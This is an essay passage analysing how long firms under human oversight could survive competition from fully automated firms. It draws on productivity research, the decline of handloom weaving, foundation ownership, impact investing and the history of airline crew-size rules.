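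Some of the contrast between countries may come from how statisticians clean the data. *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) compares the version of the American manufacturing census that researchers commonly use with the plants' original reports, which were much more dispersed. Even after extreme values were removed, measured allocative efficiency, or how well inputs are distributed to the plants that use them best, was around 5 times higher in the cleaned data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher for 2012. Cleaning removes real mistakes, but it may also remove real differences between plants. Comparing heavily cleaned American data with less heavily cleaned data from elsewhere could therefore make American markets look harsher on less efficient firms than they are.

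*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. About 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Competition between firms is poorly suited to removing inefficiency of that kind, because profits from a company's good plants can cover losses at its bad ones.

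It is hard to tell from a survey whether good management makes plants productive or productive plants can afford good management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At 14 randomly chosen plants, they stayed another four months to introduce practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the plants that got only the diagnosis, and their firms opened more plants within three years.

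The practices were profitable and were not secret. The researchers concluded that the firms had mainly lacked information, and that competition had not forced the badly managed ones to close. Better-managed firms could not easily expand and take customers from them, because the owners of the better firms had limited time and were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family.

A shortage of trusted managers limited the better firms in the trial. Copies of a reliable AI manager would remove that shortage, so the trial is weaker evidence that human-overseen firms can survive competition from automated ones.

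### Profit decides who survives

Productivity figures usually overstate the efficiency of plants that charge high prices, because statistical agencies record what a plant earned more often than how much it made. Imagine one bakery that makes a loaf for $2.00 and sells it for $2.10, and another that makes a loaf for $2.40 and sells it for $3.00. The second bakery takes in $1.25 for each dollar it spends and the first only $1.05, so the usual measure rates the second as more productive even though it spends more on every loaf.

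Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on survival by studying industries in which they could observe each producer's quantities and prices. Plants that produced more output from the same inputs tended to charge less, while plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand each affected survival, and earlier studies had understated both effects by failing to separate them.

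A firm's survival therefore depends on its profit. Efficiency helps because lower costs raise profit at any given price, but a firm with higher costs can survive if its customers pay enough. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* raises the possibility that the businesses displaced by newcomers are less profitable but not less productive. In the bakery example, the efficient baker closes first if the rent goes up by 20 cents a loaf.

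The same research found that young producers charged lower prices than older ones, so revenue figures understated the young producers' efficiency. An automated newcomer that undercuts its rivals to win customers could likewise look mediocre in the statistics for years, and established firms could miss that its costs were far below theirs.

### Why weak producers stay open

Syverson uses a simple model to explain why an efficient producer does not cut its price and take the whole market. A firm pays a cost to enter that it cannot recover, learns how productive it is, and opens only if it can at least break even. Firms keep entering until the expected profit just equals the cost of entry. Producers below some cut-off level of productivity close or never open, but those above it can differ widely in productivity because even the best one cannot keep growing profitably. As it expands, either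 its costs rise or it has to cut its price to find more buyers.

If many automated firms enter and push prices down, the minimum productivity a firm needs to survive rises. A human-overseen firm can then fall below that cut-off even if it has changed nothing.

Distance is one of several things that keep the cut-off low in practice. Syverson (2004) gives the example of manufactured ice, which varies little between plants but is expensive to transport, so customers do not readily switch to a better plant far away. He found a similar pattern in ready-mixed concrete, where plants in markets with more densely packed customers were more productive and differed less in productivity. Distance gives little protection to a firm that delivers its work over the internet, and none to a firm whose automated rival opens across the street.

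Customers may also pay more for a restaurant's food or a supplier's reliability if they prefer it, though how much more depends on how readily they switch. Switching can be expensive. A company that spends $100,000 a year on bookkeeping might have to pay $50,000 to move its records to another provider. If the rival is 10% cheaper, the move takes five years to pay for itself, and many customers will not bother. If the rival charges half as much, it takes one year. Switching costs therefore offer much less protection against a far cheaper rival, and an AI that can transfer the records cheaply would reduce that protection further.

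A less efficient firm can survive for a long time if it has already paid for its equipment. Suppose an old mill spends $80 per unit on wages, power and materials, while a new automated mill would cost $55 per unit to run and $30 per unit to build. The old mill's owners do better to keep it open at any price above $80, even though it would not be worth building again. A new mill would need a price of at least $85 to cover its costs, so nobody builds one until the old mill wears out or the technology improves. This protects shipyards and steelworks much more than consultancies or online shops, which have few machines.

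Slow imitation also protects weak firms, since good methods do not spread by themselves. Winter (2004), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, a talk he first gave in 1967, compared a firm's technique to a cake recipe. A list of ingredients is not enough to bake from, and even the recipe does not specify how thick "stir until thick" is. He thought it was much easier to teach such skills to people than to write them down in full. When Bloom and colleagues returned to the Indian mills nine years later, the improved plants had dropped about half of the new practices, though they were still better managed than the comparison plants. Few of the practices had spread to other firms.

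An owner can copy an AI manager without anyone having to write down what it knows. Within an automated company, or among the customers of one AI developer, this largely removes the delay that Winter described, though rival owners may still find the model hard to obtain. Human-overseen firms would benefit too, since they can use the same models.

Finally, lenders can provide the outside resources that Friedman mentioned. After Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, its banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap studied these "zombie" firms in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008). They classed a listed company as a zombie if it paid less interest than even very safe borrowers would. By their count, zombies made up 5–15% of firms until 1993 and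 more than 25% in each year after 1994. The zombies held down prices and held on to workers, which discouraged healthier firms from entering and investing.

Zombie companies also became more common outside Japan. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann, of the Bank for International Settlements, defined zombies as companies whose earnings did not cover their interest and whose market value was low for their industry. By this definition, the share of listed companies in 14 advanced economies that were zombies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. About a quarter of the zombies eventually left the market, while about 60% recovered, often only temporarily.

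A large group of unprofitable firms can therefore survive for a decade or more. But Japanese banks supported their borrowers because they had already lent them money, and a bank has no such reason to finance a new human-overseen firm. Owners who accept low returns could also support unprofitable firms with their own money, and might do so more deliberately than the banks did.

### How fast a cost gap could remove firms

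A simple model shows how much the size of the gap matters. Let *R* be the human-overseen firms' market share divided by the fully automated firms' share, and let *G* be the cost gap. Suppose that *R* falls at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the gap:

d(log *R*)/d*t* = −*k* × log *G*

After *t* years, *R* is its starting value times *G*^(−*kt*), and the time it takes to halve is

log 2 / (*k* × log *G*)

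The constant *k* measures the strength of selection. It is high where customers switch easily and investors quickly move money to lower-cost firms, and low where distance, old equipment or lenient banks protect less efficient firms. The table uses an assumed value of *k* = 0.5 a year and includes 0.1 for comparison.

| Cost gap | Time for the ratio to halve, *k* = 0.5 | Time for the ratio to halve, *k* = 0.1 | Time to fall from 50% of the market to 1%, *k* = 0.5 |
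| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 139 years | 697 years | 924 years |
| 1.105 (log gap 0.1) | 14 years | 69 years | 92 years |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 7 months | 3 years | 4 years |

Human-overseen firms would survive longer than anyone could usefully forecast if their costs were 1% higher than those of fully automated firms. They would last most of a human lifetime if their costs were about 10% higher, and only a few years if their costs were ten times as high. In the earlier example, human-overseen firms' sales grew ten percentage points a year more slowly, which corresponds to costs only about 1.22 times as high when *k* is 0.5.

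The beginning of such a process is easy to miss. If automated firms start with 1% of a market and have a twofold cost advantage, they need about 13 years to reach half of it. Their share stays below 10% for the first six years, so an observer during that time could reasonably report that human-overseen firms were doing fine. After another 13 years, human-overseen firms have 1% of the market.

The gap would probably not stay constant either. If AI keeps improving and human approval does not, log *G* might start at zero and grow by 0.1 a year. The two kinds of firm then start out equally efficient, but with *k* = 0.5 the human-overseen firms have 35% of the market after five years, 8% after ten and less than half a percent after fifteen. Extrapolating from the first five years would therefore badly underestimate how quickly they lose market share over the next ten.

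The model, in which the human-overseen firm shrinks smoothly for ever, leaves out customer loyalty and fixed costs. Customers who firmly prefer the firm's product would stop its decline at some level. But a real firm closes once it can no longer cover its rent and other fixed costs.

### What today's gaps leave out

The twofold differences among American plants do not show that a human-overseen firm could survive with twice its rival's costs, because the spread can last while the plants at the bottom change. In the studies Syverson surveys, a plant that is some distance from its industry's average one year is, on average, only 60–80% as far from it the next. If that pattern continued, only 8–33% of the original distance would remain after five years. Errors in the data exaggerate these changes, and some differences are surely permanent, but plants' relative positions clearly change a lot.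 According to Syverson, one of the field's most robust findings is that more productive producers are more likely to survive, in almost any country, period or industry.

So the gap between an industry's strong and weak plants can stay the same for decades while its weak plants recover or close and other plants become weak. A badly run plant can recover by hiring a better manager. Recovery is harder for a human-overseen firm if its handicap is the approval process, which it can streamline but not drop. It is more like a plant that stays near the bottom of its industry every year, and few plants seem to survive there for long.

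The gaps were also measured only among firms that were open at the time. Firms with ten times their rivals' costs may be missing from the data because they closed quickly or never opened. Firms survive with a twofold gap in many markets and a fivefold gap in some, but the data can't establish what happens to firms that are much further behind.

People ran all these firms, including the best ones. Efficient companies expanded slowly in part because they had to find managers, train staff and pass on methods that nobody had fully written down. So *k* could be higher when the efficient competitor is software.

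Some research on organisations suggests that competition does not always eliminate weaker firms. The review *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become well established early. It also describes William Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, because their size and institutional position protect them. Nearly all of today's big companies are human-overseen, so they have both advantages. However, a large company can also keep its position by automating its own management, in which case the company survives but its human oversight does not.

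### The handloom weavers

The British cotton industry is a historical example of a much larger technical gap. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early machines worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Handweaving grew in the meantime because machines had made yarn cheap and people were needed to weave it. Demand for approvers may boom in a similar way at businesses where AI does most of the work and people approve the results.

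The power loom then improved quickly. Edward Baines, in his *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835), compared workers making the same kind of shirting. A very good handloom weaver made two pieces a week. In 1823 a teenager minding two power looms made seven, and by 1833 a young weaver with four looms and a twelve-year-old helper made eighteen. A factory weaver's output had risen from three and a half times a skilled handworker's to nine times, though with a child's help.

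The handloom weaver figures are rough estimates by the statistician George Henry Wood. The power loom figures come from Baines and, for 1850 onwards, from official factory returns.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms in cotton | Weavers per power loom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 | 17 |
| 1829–30 | 240,000 | 55,500 | 4.3 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | 0.17 |
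| 1860–61 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 0.025 |

During the 1820s, handweavers' share of the trade collapsed, but their number barely changed because people were buying so much more cloth. Counting weavers in 1830 would therefore not have revealed their loss of share. Their number then roughly halved in ten years, to about 123,000 in 1840, and had fallen by more than nine-tenths by 1860.

The number of handweavers per power loom fell by about 14% a year from 1820 to 1850, halving every four and a half years. With *k* = 0.5, the selection model would produce that decline if handweaving cost 1.36 times as much as power-loom weaving. If it cost nine times as much, in line with the ninefold difference in output per weaver, *k* would have to be 0.07.

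The true cost gap was certainly well below ninefold. Both kinds of weaver used the same yarn, which made up much of the cost of cloth, and factory owners also had to pay for machines, buildings and coal. Forecasts can similarly overstate the savings from AI, since doing one task ten times as fast may lower the cost of the finished product by only a third.

The handweavers also narrowed the gap by accepting lower pay. Their average earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 to about 6 shillings in the early 1830s. For a weaver who made two pieces a week, that cut the labour cost of each piece from over 10 shillings to about 3. Many stayed because they had no better work, and their low pay kept handlooms in business for years after power looms had surpassed them. Handweaving survives on a large scale in India, helped by a 1985 law that reserves certain fabrics for handlooms.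 India's 2019–20 handloom census counted about 3.5 million workers.

Human reviewers could not protect a firm by accepting lower pay, as the weavers did to protect their trade. Even an unpaid reviewer would need time to read each contract, and the delay would cost the firm money.

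## Can owners keep humans in charge at a lower profit?

The owners of a human-overseen firm can keep it in business by accepting lower profit, much as the handloom weavers accepted lower pay. How long the owners can continue depends on how much profit they have to give up and whether anyone can force them to stop.

### How large a cost gap profit can cover

Suppose a fully automated firm can make a product for $80 and sell it for $100. A human-overseen firm with a cost gap of 1.1 spends $88 and still earns $12 per unit. Its profit disappears only when the gap reaches 100/80, or 1.25. In general, a firm can pay for human control out of its profit as long as

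cost gap < market price / automated rival's unit cost

Competition narrows this range by lowering the price. If automated firms cut their price to $85, profit can cover a gap of at most about 1.06, and a firm with a gap of 1.1 loses $3 on every unit.

A patient owner can keep humans in charge at a wider gap. At the original price, an investor who insists on $10 of profit per unit would automate or close the firm once its gap passed 1.125, while an owner content to break even could continue up to 1.25. Above 1.25, the firm makes a loss and needs money from another source, however patient its owner is.

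Market power widens the range because it keeps prices well above costs. A company that owns the only port near a big city could pay for a human board for decades. But it would keep the whole saving if it got rid of the board, so its owners would have to want human control for its own sake.

### Families, foundations and other patient owners

Some owners have goals besides profit. An *industrial foundation* is a non-profit body that owns a company and whose main goal is usually to preserve it. Bosch, Rolex and Tata all have such owners. Nobody has a personal claim on the foundation's profits, so nobody can press it for dividends.

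Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, against 10% of the rest. Part of the difference arises because founders typically hand over companies that are already mature, perhaps 30 years old, so companies that failed young never enter the foundation group. But among companies that had reached age 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

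Founders may also choose this form of ownership for companies they already expect to last. The advantage is less clear compared with family firms. After adjusting for size and profitability, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how often companies closed or merged into others.

The study did not measure whether long-term ownership costs money. Thomsen and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that foundation-owned companies compete successfully with others. They also cite findings that private firms outperform listed ones and that family firms invest less in long-term projects, especially research and development. Many patient owners may therefore be earning ordinary profits. If so, we can infer little from their companies' long lives about how a firm would fare on permanently lower profits.

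Foundations are not especially tolerant of losses, either. After a year of negative earnings, managers were more likely to leave foundation-owned companies than family-owned ones, possibly because families find it hard to dismiss relatives. A foundation that exists to preserve a company might also decide that automating the company's management is the best way to do so. A founder who wanted people to stay in charge would have to write that into the foundation's charter and accept that the rule might ruin the company.

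Members of a worker cooperative have a more direct reason to accept lower profit, since their own jobs could depend on the vote. Members of a consumer cooperative might prefer lower prices. A public body, such as a city bus company, can run at a loss for as long as taxpayers cover the loss, so its human managers depend more on budget votes than on sales.

### Takeovers and creditors

An owner who accepts a lower profit to keep humans in charge makes the company attractive to buyers who would automate it. Suppose a human-overseen company earns $8 million a year and would earn $12 million if fully automated. If investors value companies at ten times earnings, it is worth $80 million now and would be worth $120 million after automation. A buyer could offer shareholders $100 million, 25% more than their shares are worth now, and still gain $20 million by automating the company.

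Shareholders who want to keep humans in control cannot stop a takeover if the majority accept the offer. A family with most of the votes can refuse, but its heirs may be willing to sell. Foundation control is more secure. Thomsen and Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, write that it "completely blocks the market for corporate control", the market in which buyers compete to take over companies.

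This protection makes it harder to raise money. An owner who will not give up votes has less to offer new shareholders, so the company has to finance most of its growth from its profits, which human control may already have reduced.

Even a patient owner has to pay lenders. In the Danish study, the average foundation-owned company financed 52% of its assets with its owners' money, against 42% at other companies. If the rest were all loans at 6% interest, the foundation-owned company would need to earn 2.9% on its assets to pay its lenders, and the other company 3.5%. If profitable automated firms borrowed so much that interest rates rose to 10%, these figures would be 4.8% and 5.8%. A company earning 5% on its assets could then pay its lenders if it had borrowed as much as the foundation-owned company, but not if it had borrowed as much as the other. A company with no debt avoids this problem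 but grows more slowly.

### How much return investors give up

Investors already accept lower returns for other causes. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, studied venture capital funds that pursue a social or environmental goal as well as profit. These funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year than traditional ones. Investors may not have expected all of that shortfall, but the researchers estimated from the investors' choices that they were willing to accept 2.5–3.7 points less when they invested.

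According to an earlier summary of the research, also called *Impact Investing*, development organisations, banks and public pension funds would give up a good deal of their returns, but endowments and private pension funds would give up nothing. Legal restrictions, such as the American law that governs private pensions, reduced investors' willingness to accept lower returns. A pension fund might therefore be unable to support human-overseen firms at a loss to its members, even if its managers wanted to.

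Ordinary fund investors give up much less, and they change their minds. *Demand for ESG* measured how much more investors would pay for index funds with environmental, social and governance goals. The premium rose from 0.03 percentage points in 2019 to 0.17 in 2020, then fell to minus 0.33 in 2023, meaning investors wanted compensation for holding these funds. The premium stayed positive among European investors. These figures include any financial benefit that investors expected, so they do not measure generosity alone.

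No comparable evidence exists on how much return investors would give up to keep humans in charge of companies. If they valued human control as much as venture investors value social goals, they might accept returns about three percentage points a year lower. That would cover a modest oversight cost but would fall far short of the gap with an automated firm that earned several times as much.

### Keeping a stable size or a stable share

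Even a small sacrifice adds up when owners reinvest their profits. Suppose human-overseen and fully automated firms start with equal pools of capital and reinvest everything they earn, with continuous compounding. If the human-overseen pool earns a rate *r* and the automated pool earns *R*, the human-overseen share of all capital after *t* years is

1 / (1 + e^((*R* − *r*)*t*))

If the human-overseen pool grows at 5% a year and the automated pool at 8%, the human-overseen pool holds about 29% of the total after 30 years. If the automated pool grows at 30% instead, that share is about 8% after ten years. The human-overseen pool still grows in both cases. The table also includes owners who spend all their profit and keep their capital constant.

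| Human-overseen pool | Automated pool, all reinvested | Years | Human-overseen capital, as a multiple of its start | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, all reinvested | 8% | 30 | 4.5 | 29% |
| 5%, all spent | 8% | 30 | 1 | 8% |
| 5%, all reinvested | 30% | 10 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 5%, all spent | 30% | 10 | 1 | 5% |

A firm can stay the same size by covering its costs and replacing what wears out, but to keep its share of the economy it has to grow as fast as its rivals. A family that wants its shipyard to keep building ships under human direction only needs the firm to stay the same size. Anyone who hopes that human-overseen firms will keep steering the economy needs something closer to a stable share, and restraint by most owners will not secure that if a single founder of the kind Byrnes imagines reinvests everything at a 30% return.

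Automated firms probably could not keep earning 30% once their own expansion bid up their costs. A human-overseen pool of capital that earned 5% and reinvested all of it could keep up if the automated firms' owners spent three-eighths of their income at returns of 8%, or five-sixths at returns of 30%.

Saving also affects survival in asset markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in a complete market, where people can trade on every possible event, survival depends on patience as well as beliefs. The paper examines the popular idea that markets move wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs.

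Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index. It equals

log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The discount factor, *β*, measures how much a trader values the next period compared with the present one. The true probability of each event is *p*, the trader believes it is *q*, and the sum covers all events. A trader whose index is below another trader's eventually loses everything.

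Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One trader estimates the chance correctly and has a *β* of 0.95, while another thinks it is 60% and has a *β* of 0.98. In the simplest version of the model, the first trader spends 5% of her wealth in each period and the second spends 2%. The second trader has the higher index, about −0.041 compared with −0.051, so she ends up with nearly all the wealth despite her mistake because she spends less.

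Thrift could likewise help owners who accept a lower return, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone in the model can buy the same assets, while these owners refuse to invest in automated firms. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, study a closer case, in which some investors can trade only some of the assets. They find that such limits change prices and who gets what. Blume and Easley also show that their result can fail in incomplete markets.

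The result in *The Market Organism* may also fail if the economy grows too quickly, because its proof requires a limit on total resources. With such a limit, a trader's consumption falls toward zero along with her share. If AI makes the economy much larger, she could still have plenty to consume with a tiny share.

Rapid growth could even make a small human-overseen firm easier to keep. If the firm loses $3 million a year, its owner needs $37.5 million of automated-company shares to cover the loss when the shares return 8% a year, but only $10 million when they return 30%. Wealthy people could support many firms this way. The firms would then depend on the automated companies' returns and on their owners keeping control of the shares.

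### When every firm's automation shrinks the market

The discussion so far has assumed that an owner's sacrifice affects only that owner's profit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which firms also affect one another through their workers' spending. Laid-off workers buy less, which hurts every firm that sells to them. Each firm foresees this but automates anyway, because its rivals lose most of those sales.

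The model has *N* identical firms that each choose once, at the same time, what share of their jobs to automate. A job costs *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automation saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a share *η* of their wages elsewhere and spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's product. Each automated job therefore removes

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

from the industry's sales. The firms divide total sales equally, so each bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss it causes. The cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to *k* for the hardest, which gives these automation rates:

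Each firm on its own: (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

All firms together: (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

With a wage of $100 and values similar to the researchers' illustrative ones, AI does a job for $30, saving the firm $70, but each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automates the job loses only $5 of those sales. If *k* is $100, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. Compared with no automation, profit rises by about $1.63 per original job at 65% and $6.13 at 35%.

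An owner who automates no jobs while the other six automate 65% does far worse. Its profit falls by $19.50 per job, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales and it saves nothing on wages. If six owners agreed to act together, they would automate 40% of their jobs while the seventh stayed at 65%. Each of the six could then gain by breaking the agreement. A monopolist would automate 35% without any agreement, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

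Giving workers a share of the profits would reduce automation only slightly. Even if firms paid out all their profits to workers, the automation rate in this example would fall only from 65% to about 61%, because workers spend only half of that money on the industry's product. Real worker-owners might automate less than this, because they can vote to protect their jobs, which the model doesn't include. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, which would have to be $30 in the same example to bring the rate down to 35%.

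These results depend on displaced workers losing income. If those workers found better-paid work elsewhere, firms would automate too little. The basic model also fixes wages and assumes that owners spend none of their profit on the industry's product. The researchers relax both assumptions and find that the excess automation usually shrinks but does not disappear. Their model still covers only one industry and one period, and they present it as a warning about a possible weakness in the economy, because layoffs on the necessary scale have not yet happened.

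The model also concerns jobs rather than control, so humans may still oversee a firm that automates 65% of its jobs. But the lost spending lowers the product's price, by about $23 per unit in this example, which leaves every owner less profit to pay for human control.

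## How long do legally required human jobs last?

An owner who pays for human control out of profit has higher costs than rivals who don't. A law can remove that disadvantage by requiring every rival to pay for it too.

Suppose a fully automated airline could carry a passenger for $100. A human-overseen airline spends $6 more on a second pilot and $4 more on managers who approve its decisions, so its cost gap is 1.10. If the law requires a second pilot on every airliner, the automated airline's cost rises to $106 and the gap falls to 110/106, or about 1.04. With the selection strength assumed earlier (*k* = 0.5), the ratio of the human-overseen airlines' market share to their rivals' would halve in about 37 years instead of 15.

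The human-overseen airline still pays the extra $4 because the law protects the pilots' jobs but not human management.

The law also has to apply to everyone who competes for the same customers. A two-driver rule for lorries does little for domestic hauliers if foreign lorries may enter with one driver. A similar rule for trains can apply to every railway and still push freight onto the roads. Legislators can repeal any of these rules, and the firms that pay to comply have an ongoing reason to ask them to.

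Some firms have a reason to support laws that require human workers. In 1947, American regulators held hearings on whether large airliners should carry a flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the engines and other systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) records that most of the industry objected, except Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three, and Eastern and TWA, the two airlines committed to buying it. Those two airlines were going to pay for the engineer anyway, and a rule would make their rivals pay too. Human-overseen firms could lobby for mandates for the same reason.

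### Two pilots in every airliner

The United States first required a copilot in 1931, on aircraft that carried at least 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds. Few aircraft of the time were that big, so most passengers still flew with one pilot. European Union rules now require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, apart from some turboprops. Britain requires two on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kg, and *Single-pilot airline operations* points out that this requirement is in legislation, so a regulator alone cannot drop it.

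Automation already does much of the flying. The autopilot usually controls an airliner from shortly after take-off until the approach, and many airliners can land themselves in fog. In 2020, Airbus completed test flights in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras. The second pilot mainly checks the first one's work, shares the workload when something breaks, and takes over if the first pilot falls ill.

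This costs a passenger very little. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers at $226,600 in May 2024. If benefits and training add 30% and a pilot flies 700 hours a year, an hour of flying costs the airline about $421. An airliner with 180 seats that is five-sixths full carries 150 people, so the second pilot costs

$421 / 150 ≈ $2.80 per passenger-hour

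A copilot costs each passenger about $5.60 on a two-hour flight, or under 3% of a $200 fare. The true figure is probably lower, because copilots earn less than captains. On a ten-hour flight with 250 passengers, a relief pilot costs each passenger about $17.

The same $5.60 matters much more to the airline. In June 2025, the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, forecast a net profit of about $7.20 per passenger for the year. If only one airline were allowed to fly with one pilot, it could nearly double its profit on a short flight. But if every airline were allowed to, competition would make them pass most of the saving on to passengers.

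Airlines therefore have less to gain from repeal than their wage bills suggest. Manufacturers have pushed hardest for it, since it could help them sell new aircraft. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus presented the plan as a way for pilots to organise their work and rest better. Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* describes a joint project between Airbus and Cathay Pacific that aimed to start such long-haul flights by 2025. It also describes trials by Lufthansa, which had no plans to adopt the practice. No such service had started by the end of 2025.

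### How the flight engineer disappeared

The third crew member, the flight engineer, is the best precedent for what might happen to the second. After a series of accidents involving four-engine airliners, President Truman appointed a board in 1947 to investigate air safety. The board recommended hearings, where pilots and flight engineers argued that traffic, radio work and complicated engines were tiring crews out. Airlines replied that an engineer's old duties, such as repairing aircraft at remote airfields, no longer existed on domestic routes. In 1948, regulators required an engineer on every transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

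The first American passenger jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, therefore had a crew of three. According to the task force's chronology, versions for foreign airlines and the armed forces omitted the third position. Seven years later, in April 1965, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the workload on each new aircraft, and it approved the DC-9 for two pilots the same year.

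Flight engineers kept working after the 17-year legal mandate ended. The new rule covered only aircraft types certified after January 1, 1964, so older types kept their engineers and the instrument panels that someone had to monitor. Concorde still carried a flight engineer when it retired in 2003.

Union contracts also kept a third person on aircraft that did not legally need one. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but arbitrators gave United's pilots a third crew member in 1970, and three smaller airlines accepted the same arrangement. One of them, Frontier, dropped the third pilot in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike the next year when their company tried to do the same, and a presidential emergency board settled the dispute in the company's favour in 1979. United flew its 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew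 airliner*.

That year the pilots' union ALPA threatened a walkout over a larger DC-9, and the settlement included a presidential task force on crew size. McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired it with a NASA pilot and an air force general. They had 120 days to complete their work.

Both sides cited statistics. Boeing's study found that jets with two crew members had a better safety record than jets with three. A critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents and found the opposite. A joint study by United and ALPA reported that the third person noticed more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot. McLucas and colleagues found that pilots tended to believe in whichever crew size they were used to.

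The strongest evidence was that two-pilot jets had been flying for about 15 years. In 1980 they made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in the United States, and no American airline had a fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. The task force concluded unanimously that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on the new DC-9 or the coming Boeing 757 and 767. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to ALPA. Eastern had already promised its unions a third cockpit seat on the 757, but the aircraft went into service with two-person crews.

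The union had conceded during the inquiry that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. Because it had framed the job as a matter of safety, a good enough safety record could justify eliminating the job.

### One pilot at the controls

EASA has now studied the next reduction, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both on duty for take-off and landing. Researchers from the Dutch and German national aerospace centres surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two sets of simulator experiments with solo periods of up to two and a half hours. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

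One difficulty is noticing that the pilot at the controls has fallen ill. In a simulation study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, and a colleague can spot sweating or odd behaviour and ask about it. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less reliable, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that checks for illogical commands is little help during the hours when the pilot doesn't need to give any.

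Waking the other pilot is a slow remedy because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews mostly found it unrealistic to keep a captain out of an emergency until a fixed recovery period had passed. The pilot flying alone also could not leave the seat, even though healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average.

Cross-checking, in which each pilot monitors the other's actions, may be the hardest part to replace. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and did not correct the mistake until the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. But not every experiment favoured two pilots. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up, although that pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments had few participants.

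Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well several of the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them details. They concluded that the second pilot should stay because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove one, not because they had shown that one-pilot cruising is dangerous. If the burden had been on those who want to keep the second pilot, the same evidence might have allowed the change.

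The existing rule also makes that burden hard to meet. *Cleared to Dream*, a campaign by ALPA, estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene end without an accident, and credits teams of at least two pilots with about 50 million such outcomes. These figures don't show how many of those malfunctions one pilot would have managed, because the law has not allowed airlines to test this.

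A small trial would hardly help. Showing with 95% confidence that fatal accidents happen on fewer than 1 in 5 million flights takes about 15 million flights without one, by the rule used earlier for rare AI errors. Twenty long-haul aircraft making two flights a day each would take about a thousand years to fly that many, and a thousand aircraft would take about twenty years. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators, engineering analysis and experience from ordinary flights. EASA expects a future "smart cockpit" to be proven first with two pilots on board, as Gilbert (2025) reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*.

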